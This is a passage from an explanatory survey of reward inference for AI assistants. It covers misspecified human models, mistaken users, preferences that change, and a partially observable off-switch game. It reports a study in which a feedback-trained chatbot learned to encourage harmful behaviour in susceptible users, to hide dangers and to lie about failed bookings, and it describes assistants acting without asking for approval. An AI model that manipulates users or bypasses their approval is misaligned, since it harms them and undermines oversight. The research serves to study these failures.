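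Chan and colleagues measured errors by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the true reward function. The loss can grow without limit as the assistant becomes confident in a wrong answer. One set of tests had 64 possible reward functions, so an assistant that considers them equally likely has a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.2, before it observes anything. They found that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the prior.

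Their example of a short-sighted person crossing a grid shows why. Suppose a nearby reward is worth 1 to her and one further away is worth 4, but she looks only four steps ahead. She can't see the larger reward, so she goes to the smaller one.

Suppose a person takes a nearby reward worth 1 because she doesn't look far enough ahead to consider one worth 4, five steps further away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a good planner would make that choice only if the nearby reward were worth at least 4 × 0.99⁵, or about 3.8. An assistant that assumes she plans well therefore overestimates the nearby reward almost fourfold, and may take her there when it could easily have taken her to the better one. An assistant that knows how far ahead she looks draws the weaker but correct conclusion that the nearby reward is worth something to her.

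With the right model, a bias can make it easier to infer what someone wants. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver who wants to merge into traffic, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whichever reward function she had, so watching her revealed almost nothing about what she wanted. The log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 (ln 4) for an assistant that hadn't watched. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Her behaviour depended more on what she wanted, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

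In these simulations, modelling the bias wrongly therefore did much more harm than the bias itself. An assistant that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did one that modelled the person as short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it. However, each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have several, possibly including some that psychologists haven't discovered yet.

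### An error placed exactly where it hurts

These examples involve fairly large mistakes about people. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines what happens as the mistake becomes smaller.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the error in the human model. For each action, it takes the logarithm of the real probability divided by the probability the model assumes, then averages these logarithms over the person's real behaviour. It is zero only when the real and assumed probabilities match. In the file example, users who want archiving drag the file to the bin with probability 0.3. If the assistant assumes 0.02, the divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.02) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.98), or about 0.58. If it assumes 0.2, the divergence is about 0.03.

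The first theorem covers people whose actions vary continuously, such as how hard they press a pedal, and an assistant that picks the value of θ that best fits what it has observed. However small the allowed divergence, there is a possible person who stays within it but whose θ the assistant gets wrong by more than 70% of the largest possible error.

The proof relies on a quirk in people's behaviour at exactly the point the assistant observes. In the example, a dial can be set anywhere from 0 to 1. People with θ near 0 like low settings and people with θ near 1 like high ones. The assistant sees somebody set the dial to the very top and infers that θ is about 1. But if people with θ below 0.001 have a quirk that makes them a billion times likelier to choose a setting in a tiny interval at the top, the correct inference is that θ is about 0.

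If the sliver is a trillionth of the dial wide, these people still set the dial there less than once in a thousand tries. The quirk hardly affects their overall behaviour, and the divergence stays below 0.02.

Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, and the numbers support that view. The quirk has to cover exactly the settings the assistant recorded, and most records of this person's behaviour would contain no sign of it. But the theorem shows that a small divergence guarantees nothing by itself, so any guarantee needs a further assumption about people.

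### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of any action's probability, plotted against θ, must have a single peak and bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. If raising θ has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

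If this holds for both the real person and the assumed model, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert^{2}\big]\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the assistant's estimate, $\theta^{*}$ is the truth and D is the divergence, averaged over the situations the person actually gets into.

With plenty of data, the true θ, used with the wrong human model, fits her behaviour worse than a perfect description would by exactly D. No value of θ can fit better than a perfect description, so the assistant's estimate fits better than the true θ by at most D. But because of the curvature, an estimate at distance d from the true θ must fit better than the true θ by at least cd²/2, so d² can't exceed 2D/c.

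The limit applies to the squared error, so making the human model a hundred times more accurate, as measured by D, reduces the limit on the error itself only tenfold. If c is 1 and D is 0.03, the typical error in θ is at most about 0.24.

The limit also depends heavily on c. For example, a person might choose once between two options under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, where θ is how much better the first option is. The curvature is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she picks the first option. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the curvature falls from 0.09 to 0.001, and 2/c rises from about 22 to about 2,000. The same c has to work for every θ the assistant considers, so the guarantee is weak if, under some of those values, she would almost never pick the worse option.

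Log-concavity can also fail altogether when a person behaves sensibly. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid where going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6. If the person goes up, values of θ near 0 and near 10 explain the move equally well, and a slight error in the human model can shift the estimate from one end to the other. They warn that someone who relied on the guarantee where it doesn't apply could make a catastrophic inference without knowing it.

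They also worked out how much divergence particular biases can cause. If the person's discount factor differs from the one the assistant assumes, D is at most a constant times the difference, but the constant is very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit on D is 500, whereas D was 0.58 for the mistake that emptied the bin.

Because these limits are so loose, the experiments are better evidence. In the first set, a simulated person crossed a grid towards a goal worth 3, and the assistant had to estimate that value on a scale from 1 to 4. She could stop early at a waypoint worth 1, and 30% of her moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated that risk and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In three different grids, the error in the estimate grew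 at most in proportion to D.

Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the assistant had to infer where the pad was. The ten human players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an assistant that assumed skilled play would infer the wrong location. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and gradually changed the assistant's human model from skilled play to the imitation. As they did, the estimate of the pad's location improved steadily, and they saw no case where a small error in the model caused a very bad estimate.

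This is the best evidence here that better models of people lead to better inferences. Its main weakness is that the assistant had to infer only one number in each test, within a known range. A reward function for ordinary life has far more unknowns, so many more reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly which errors in the model of behaviour do no harm, assuming unlimited data and allowing almost any reward function. They used two standards. The weaker one requires the inferred reward function to lead to the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger one also requires it to rank all the other policies in the same order.

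Common models of human behaviour include one that assumes people always choose optimally, the Boltzmann model, and maximum causal entropy. The last assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random.

| Assumed model | Harmless errors, if the best policies must be right | Harmless errors, if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and it can fail even when people are optimal |
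| Boltzmann | Any, if every action is possible and the best ones are always likeliest | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

The Boltzmann model performs best. Under the weaker standard, it works even for people who are much more careless than it assumes, or careless in a different pattern, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other. Alice doesn't meet that condition, because she put off her paper on eight days when writing it was the better choice.

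The table lists a wrong β as harmless, but a wrong β led the assistant in the file example to empty the bin. Milli and colleagues' maximum-likelihood assistant made up for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards. The assistant in the file example couldn't do this because it had only two reward functions to choose from, each with a fixed scale.

None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount factor or in the assumed dynamics of the world (how likely each action is to lead to each result). Both are easy to get wrong. Researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary widely.

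### Almost the right discount factor

The problem with the discount factor comes from payoffs that cancel out. Suppose an assistant assumes that γ is 0.90. An action that pays 90 now and loses 100 one step later is then worth 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0. Adding these two payoffs to a person's reward function would change nothing about how she behaves, and neither would adding 900,000 and −1,000,000. More generally, the assistant can't distinguish a reward function R from

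$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where Φ assigns any number at all to each state. In the example, Φ is 100 for one state and 0 for the others, so she receives 0.90 × 100 on entering that state and loses 100 on leaving it.

This does no harm if γ really is 0.90, but if it is 0.91, the larger pair is worth 900,000 − 910,000 = −10,000. An assistant whose estimate happened to include that pair would treat the action as very harmful, although the person is indifferent to it.

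A wrong view of the dynamics causes the same kind of trouble. If the assistant thinks a coin is fair, it values a bet of 1,000,000 on heads at nothing on average, so it can't tell from the person's behaviour whether such a bet is part of her reward function. If heads comes up 51% of the time, the bet is worth 20,000 on average.

Any error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics, however small, can lead to an inferred reward function about as far from the truth as one picked at random. Skalse and Abate showed this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), though in 2023 they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5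 apart. They proved that with any such error, no distance below 0.5 from the true reward function can be guaranteed.

They also considered small errors in the predicted behaviour. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 values one option 0.01 more than another. She picks it with probability 0.5025. If she valued it 0.01 less than the other, the probability would be 0.4975. An error of half a percentage point in the human model is enough to reverse the inferred preference. This matters little when β = 1, because she barely cares which option she gets, but if β were really 0.001, the same probabilities would mean that the options differ in value by 10.

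### Why the theorems disagree

Hong and colleagues proved that a small error in the discount factor causes only a limited error in θ, while Skalse and Abate proved that it can ruin the inference. Both results are correct because the two groups assume different things about what the assistant is trying to infer.

Payoffs that cancel out don't affect behaviour, so reward functions that differ only in such payoffs fit the behaviour equally well. The fit then has no single peak, so c is zero and the limit of 2/c is infinite. Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that one θ fits best, but Skalse and Abate say this assumption is untrue in most real cases.

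Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between two values of θ. Doubling every reward moves θ a long way without changing what anybody should do. But rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 are very close together, even though they make opposite actions best.

Their results describe the worst case, as they acknowledge. A single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if inference works for nearly all the others. A learning method that prefers small or simple reward functions would be unlikely to infer payoffs of 900,000 and −1,000,000 that almost cancel out. Designers could also exclude such reward functions from the start, but they would have to be sure that the true reward function was still among those left. Otherwise, a robot can do worse than if it had simply obeyed, as happened with some of Milli and colleagues' robots that lacked the features people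 cared about.

The experiments are therefore a better guide than the worst case for a narrow task with a few unknowns, such as finding a landing pad. But the assumptions behind the reassuring theorem are hard to defend when an assistant has to work out what someone values in general. Skalse and Abate advise combining behaviour with other kinds of evidence and checking the inferred rewards carefully.

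### Learning the bias along the way

An assistant could treat the person's biases as another hidden state and infer them while it helps, instead of fixing the human model in advance. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, designed an assistant that does this for people facing a new problem, such as an architect designing a house for a new client. The assistant starts without knowing the person's reward function or biases, and has only one project in which to learn about both.

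The assistant mainly gives advice such as "have you considered doing this?" In its model of the person, she first picks the best action she can think of, then chooses between that action and the suggestion using the Boltzmann formula, based on how valuable each seems to her. With β = 1, she accepts a suggestion with probability 0.88 if it seems better than her own action by 2. If a bias makes the same suggestion seem worse than her own action by 1, the probability falls to 0.27.

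A person's reactions to an assistant's suggestions are evidence about both her goals and her biases. If she is planning a day trip and turns down a museum on the far side of town, she may dislike museums, or she may be overestimating the travel time. If the assistant then suggests a museum next door, the two explanations predict different answers. The assistant plans ahead by simulating many possible people, so it can consider how much it would learn from each suggestion.

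De Peuter and Kaski tested this with simulated people on planning day trips and managing a stock of products. The advising assistant earned significantly more reward for them than methods that first learned a reward function and then made all the decisions. An assistant that inferred biases also did better than one that ignored them.

This doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The assistant can separate goals from biases only because its designers assumed that people tend to choose what seems better to them, and gave it a list of ways they might misjudge. That is a normative assumption. If someone has a bias that isn't on the list, the assistant will attribute her behaviour to a wrong bias or a wrong goal. The experiments don't test this, because the simulated people followed the same general model of choice that the assistant used.

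Giving advice makes an assistant's mistakes less harmful, because a person can ignore a bad suggestion but not an action the assistant has already taken. De Peuter and Kaski also tried a version of their assistant that could make some decisions itself. It earned more reward than advice alone, but the person lost the chance to reject some of its mistakes before they took effect.

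## What happens when the person is mistaken or changes

In an assistance game, the person knows what she wants (θ), θ stays the same, and in most versions she can see the whole situation. Real users can ask for something because they are mistaken about the facts, and what they want can change while an assistant is working for them, sometimes because of what the assistant does. Either can mislead an assistant even if it has an accurate model of the person's habits and biases, so a fixed θ may not be the right thing to estimate.

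### A sensible action based on a false belief

Suppose one user in five thinks the bin on her computer stores files permanently, although the computer empties it every 30 days. These users treat the bin as an archive, so they drag a file there with probability 0.9 if they want to keep it and 0.1 if they want to delete it, since they have a delete command for that. Everyone else behaves as in the original file example.

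If the assistant knew that a user was making this mistake, a drag would lower the probability it assigns to the user wanting deletion from 0.5 to 0.1. An assistant that assumes everyone understands the bin treats the same drag as evidence that the user wants deletion, and raises the probability to 0.75.

The assistant doesn't know who is mistaken, so it must treat the person's belief as another hidden state and consider every combination of goal and belief. Suppose the user opens the file in the bin the next day, which has a probability of 0.5 if she is using the bin as an archive for a file she wants to keep, and 0.02 otherwise.

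| Goal | Belief about the bin | Prior | After the drag | After she opens the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Correct | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Archiving | Correct | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Deletion | Mistaken | 0.10 | 0.02 | Below 0.01 |
| Archiving | Mistaken | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

The assistant now thinks she probably wants the file kept and doesn't know how the bin works. The simpler assistant learns nothing from the second clue, because it treats opening a file in the bin as equally unlikely whether she wants the file kept or deleted. Its probability that she wants the file deleted stays at 0.75. Leaving the bin alone used to be safe, but it is no longer the best action, because she will lose the file within 30 days unless the assistant moves it or tells her.

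People infer each other's preferences and false beliefs together, and *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a model that does the same. In one experiment, participants explained someone's choice of where to eat when a noodle shop was closed. They often mentioned preferences or false beliefs, and the model's three most likely kinds of explanation matched theirs.

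The drawback of the extra hidden state is that any goal can explain any action if the person's belief is strange enough. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. The example works because only one mistake is possible and its frequency is given.

### Learning what someone thinks the controls do

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimated people's mistakes from their behaviour. They assumed that a person who performs badly may be acting well in the world as she imagines it. In their model she is Boltzmann-rational, but the value of each action depends on what she expects it to do:

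$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat T}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $\hat T$ is her estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and V is the value she places on that state. Ordinary IRL sets $\hat T$ equal to the true probabilities and solves for the reward R. Reddy and colleagues first gave people tasks with a known R and solved for $\hat T$. They could then use that $\hat T$ on new tasks where R was unknown.

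One known task isn't enough to infer what a person believes the buttons do. If she has only ever steered towards one target, her moves also fit the belief that every button leads to that target. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks, and in some experiments also assumed that people's beliefs are close to the truth.

In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learned the wrong rewards from a user with mistaken beliefs. IRL recovered accurate rewards when it used an estimate of those beliefs. A third method, which tried to learn the rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

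Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used. The players flew as though gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. The program inferred that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. To assist them, it worked out where a player expected each button press to take the craft, and then chose the action most likely to take it there:

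$$a^{R}=\arg\min_{a}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat T(s'\mid s,a^{H})\,\big\|\,T(s'\mid s,a)\big)$$

$a^H$ is the button she pressed, T describes the game's real physics, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the result she expected and the real one.

With this help the players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They also made 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep the craft steady. They felt more in control, even though the program often fired a different engine from the one they had chosen. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement with the same statement without the word "intended" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which could be due to chance.

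This assistant needs to infer only what the player expects to happen next, not where she wants to land. But the method described her beliefs about the game with at most seven numbers, and most people's beliefs about their files, work or friends would take far more. It also assumed that her beliefs don't change. If she learned how the lander really moves, the program would go on correcting a mistake she no longer made.

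### Requests that rest on a mistake

Language-model assistants often face mistaken users. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who gets an error because Python can't find a package, and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but in a different Python environment from the one her program is using. Reinstalling it does what she asked but doesn't fix the error.

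Ruan and colleagues examined recorded conversations between programmers and coding agents and judged about 47% of the instructions incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents noticed and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The 47% includes instructions that only left something out, so the share that reflects false beliefs is smaller.

A controlled test used 390 cases in which a request rests on a false belief, covering programming, education, culture and personal preferences. A language model wrote the cases, and another graded each proposed solution against a checklist. The table gives the average solution score out of 100. In the last column, the model being tested could also read ten turns of earlier conversation.

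| Model | Asked only to help | Told to infer the user's beliefs first | The same, with earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

A gain is unsurprising, because the instruction to infer beliefs is a hint that something may be wrong with the request. But longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain, since asking GPT-5.6 Sol to reason step by step, without mentioning beliefs, raised its score only to 26.0. When Ruan and colleagues gave models the beliefs of a randomly chosen other user, the models' scores fell on average.

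Every user in this test is mistaken, so the test does not penalize a model that always suspects a mistake. With real users, such a model would often be wrong, and it would substitute its own judgement for theirs, which OpenAI's Model Spec warns against. A fairer test would include users who know what they are doing. However, the coding conversations suggest that agents currently follow bad instructions too readily.

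Models also tend to reason as if other people had seen everything in the model's input. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) had models record what each character in a story had seen and update that character's beliefs only from that record. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on five tests of reasoning about other minds rose from 72.6% to 95.6%. The stories generally make clear who saw what, but users seldom make this clear to an assistant.

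### Whose beliefs go into the average

Once an assistant knows that someone is mistaken, it has to decide whose beliefs to use when calculating expected value. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to send lilies to a friend in hospital. She thinks lilies would cheer him up with probability 0.9 and a book with probability 0.6. The assistant has seen a message in which he mentions an allergy to lilies, so it puts the probability for lilies at 0.1, but it agrees with her about the book. Cheering him up is worth 10 to her.

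If the assistant uses her beliefs, lilies are worth 9 and the book 6, so it sends the lilies. If it uses its own, lilies are worth 1 and the book 6, so it sends the book. If it instead maximises how happy she will later think he is, its best plan may be to send lilies with a forged thank-you note.

The forged note is plainly wrong because she cares about her friend, not her impression of him. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why this is hard to build into an assistant. Her utility function takes "his happiness" as an input, but she can't observe his happiness directly. It is a variable in her model of the world, and she estimates it from what he says and how he looks. The assistant has a different model, perhaps a much more detailed one, and has to find whatever in that model corresponds to what she cares about.

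A person's behaviour gives the assistant little help, because her choices depend only on her estimates of the world. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low if she sees news coverage of mass graves, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where nobody reported them. The AI could conclude that she wants such killings kept out of the news. It also can't learn from her choices how much she values the happiness of people her actions will never affect.

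Sometimes a person wants something that nothing in the real world corresponds to. If a man wants the ghosts of his ancestors to be at peace, and there are no ghosts, an assistant with an accurate model of the world has no way to determine whether they are at peace. If it adopts his model instead, it will make worse predictions about everything his model gets wrong.

One commenter on the essay replied that people shouldn't want an assistant simply to substitute its own beliefs for theirs. If an AI is convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese, its plans will be bad however well it knows what people want. The commenter proposed that the assistant use the beliefs a person would endorse on reflection. If the person trusts the assistant's evidence, those beliefs already take it into account, so she loses nothing. People have long experience of finding out that something they valued doesn't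 exist, and the assistant could learn how they would want to handle that.

This works well for the lilies. The woman would almost certainly accept her friend's message as evidence, so her own estimate would fall to about 0.1 if she saw it. The assistant can show her the message instead of guessing what she would want if she knew. If the interruption lowers the value by 0.5, telling her and then sending what she chooses is worth 5.5 by the assistant's estimate. Proposing the book without mentioning the allergy is worth only 1, because she would overrule it. Deferring to someone protects her from the assistant's mistakes only if she has the relevant information.

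The assistant can't tell the person everything relevant to a larger decision in one message. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses older proposals to use what people would want if they were fully informed, calm and impartial, or if they "knew more, thought faster". Nobody has ever been in such a state, so an assistant that acts on these preferences relies on a model of the person that no observation can check.

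Asking her to approve each plan doesn't entirely avoid the difficulty. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up essay, points out that a search for the options people rate most highly will find options that look good to them but may not be good. The more options the assistant searches, the more likely it is to find one that she badly overrates.

### When the assistant can change θ

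Learning about the allergy changes what the woman asks for, but not how much she cares about her friend. People's underlying preferences can also change. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence from psychology and economics that people form many of their preferences as they go along. After a choice, people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially if they had no strong preference to begin with. They are also more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though both rates give the same information.

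In the file example, the assistant's question revealed a goal the user already had. But if she had no settled view, the way the assistant asked could help create one, and the assistant would then record it as her θ.

Carroll and colleagues describe these situations with a Markov decision process in which θ can change too. The transition function becomes

$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

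so the assistant's action $a_t$ can affect what the person will want next, which it couldn't in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' repeated game. Here θ covers anything about the person's state of mind that affects how she judges an outcome, including moods and beliefs as well as values.

The main example is Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values being left alone at 10 a step and conspiracy content at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values conspiracy content at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing it to him, his original values return. The table gives the total over ten steps.

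| Whose preferences count | Leave Bob alone | Always show him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Those he had at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Those he has at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Those he ends up with | 100 | 1,000 |

The middle row is close to what many recommendation systems do, because they add up clicks as they happen. Showing Bob conspiracies loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later step. The total over two steps is 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps it is 100, compared with 30, so a system that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him.

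Even a perfectly reliable off switch may not help here, because after the first step Bob doesn't want to stop the system. When he starts asking for conspiracy videos, an assistant that assumes a fixed θ can only conclude that he liked them all along.

The numbers in the middle row show that Bob is better off only if the −100 from the earlier Bob and the 100 from the later Bob are on the same scale. The same difficulty arose with the coffee and tea drinkers. Dividing all of the later Bob's values by 100 keeps his preferences in the same order, but ten steps of conspiracies are then worth −91 instead of 800.

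### Old preferences can be a trap too

Counting only the preferences Bob had at the start solves the problem if the system starts interacting with him before his conversion. If it starts afterwards, it will keep him a conspiracy theorist and draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a man wants while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, and then goes on encouraging them.

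An assistant that acts on a person's first preferences can even end up changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An assistant that counts only his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates every step at −10.

Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. A system that plans only one step ahead won't convert the original Bob, because the first exposure loses 100. But it will show people clickbait, which gets more clicks immediately but makes them trust its recommendations less. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring systems that plan further ahead.

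Carroll and colleagues use the example of Diana to answer the objection that conspiracy theories are obviously bad for Bob and that any sensible rule would take this into account. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges, values them at 100, and wants the trainer to keep nudging her even when she is tired.

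Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so a rule that uses only these numbers can't justify both leaving Bob alone and having the trainer nudge Diana. The rule would also need information about something else, such as whether the change came from exercise or from misinformation, and somebody has to decide which changes are legitimate. Kanwal and Tran suggest that changes should be ones people endorse on reflection, rest on accurate beliefs and involve no manipulation. These tests are reasonable, but applying them takes judgement, and someone who has been manipulated may endorse the result.

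Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found problems with all of them. The most cautious one lets the assistant act only if every version of the person would judge the result at least as good as having no assistant. This protects Bob, but it also prevents the assistant from getting Diana off the sofa. Each of the other seven can produce a policy that at least one version of the person would judge worse than having no assistant.

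"Maximise expected reward" is an incomplete instruction when the assistant can alter the reward, even if it knows every version of θ and can predict every change. Assistants may still be able to help people who change. As Carroll and colleagues say, friends and teachers do this without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Training on users' approval

Language models can learn from users' ratings to exploit this kind of influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft, and some users would approve if the chatbot encouraged them.

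When every user was susceptible, the model began encouraging them within a few rounds of training. When Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users susceptible, the model learned to recognise those users from their backgrounds and encourage only them, while giving everyone else proper advice. This is successful personalisation in the sense that it is the best way to earn approval from both groups.

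In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the dangers. This resembles Bob's case because the model gains by changing the person who will judge it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic.

Mixing standard safety data into the training set, even as 75% of the examples, did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful encouragement. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better, but it led a booking assistant that had learned to lie to users who couldn't see that their bookings had failed to talk people out of the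 trip instead of lying.

The experiments show that the problem can arise even if few users would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, and that a test which averages over all users can miss it entirely. They don't show how many real people would give that reward, because all the users were simulated by other language models following instructions about when to approve.

These models weren't estimating θ. They were rewarded for approval, a mistake that assistance games avoid. But the argument that an assistant in such a game has no reason to fool people depends on θ staying fixed. If the assistant can change what people want, and their later wants count, it has a reason to make people easier to please. Counting only their earlier wants removes that reason but brings back lock-in.

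### Is there a true θ at all?

Every model so far assumes that the person has a definite θ at any given moment. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, rejects this assumption. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equal. If Berlin is right, some pairs of outcomes fit neither description.

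Philosophers often use a small improvement to distinguish options that are equally good from options a person can't rank. Suppose someone can't decide between a job abroad and staying near an ageing parent. If the two were exactly equal in value to her, an extra £100 a year would make the job the better option, but it probably wouldn't settle her decision. If she still can't rank them after that improvement, no single number for each option can represent her preferences.

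An assistant in an assistance game can be unsure which utility function a person has, but Spizzirri points out that it can't represent the possibility that she has none. It will treat her hesitation as noise around a true answer and, given enough data, become confident of an answer that doesn't exist. For example, if she picks the job half the time, the Boltzmann formula assigns the options equal utility.

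One reply is to model her with several utility functions, as Benavoli and colleagues did. Spizzirri thinks this postpones the problem. When the functions disagree, the assistant still has to weigh the values against each other, pick arbitrarily or ask her, and he thinks asking about every decision would be impractical.

But the assistant doesn't have to ask about every decision. Most of what people delegate, such as finding a missing package or moving a file out of the bin, involves no conflict between liberty and mercy, and nearly any set of values would give the same answer. Where her values do conflict, she may be making up her mind rather than revealing a θ she had all along, and the assistant can carry out her decision without claiming to have predicted it. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside, and directs his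 argument mainly at systems that act on their own and change the world they work in.

He also doubts that regular updates would rescue a fixed specification, because each one "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Between updates, the system still optimises a target that may no longer fit. In his example, an assistant always gets its users' consent, but they have come to trust it so much that they agree to things they would once have refused. Updating from their recent choices would record that trust as a preference. His alternative is a system whose values develop through continuing interaction with people, though he accepts that nobody yet knows whether it can be built. Such a system would also have to handle cases like Bob's, where continuing interaction with a recommendation system changed the person.

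## What happens when the person sees only part of the world

A person can know what she wants, reason perfectly and still wrongly reject an assistant's plan because she lacks information the assistant has. The proof that an uncertain assistant should defer to a rational person assumes that she knows how good the proposed action is. Without that assumption, even an assistant with the right goal can have a reason to act without asking her.

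### Half the facts each

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the single decision of the original game but gives each side its own partial view of the situation. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she can see which. The assistant gets code for the job from another agent, and only the assistant can see whether it is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides know what running the code is worth in each.

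| Her computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 just fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. She doesn't know which code it would run. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is 2, so she approves. The average payoff of the game is then 1.

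The assistant does better if it runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average across the two versions. When the code is modern, she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, so asking is worth 2.5 on average. The whole game is now worth 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

The gain comes entirely from running legacy code on version 1.0, which is worth 3 but which she would have refused. The assistant also loses 1 by running legacy code on version 2.0, but she would have approved that anyway.

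All this depends on the assistant having the right payoffs. If legacy code actually wiped the disk on version 2.0, at a loss of 21, running it without asking would lose 9 on average. If the assistant always asked, a person who knew about that danger would refuse on both versions and lose nothing. Garber and colleagues add that the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about, so a policy that maximises them isn't always the one she would want.

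### More information, less deference

Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, it can always defer to her by asking, and this won't lower the payoff, even if she sees only part of the world. The assistant never needs to ask if she knows nothing relevant beyond what it already knows.

Between these extremes, an assistant may ask a better-informed person less often, though a designer might expect the opposite. A variant of the file game shows this. The variant has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

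| Her computer | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
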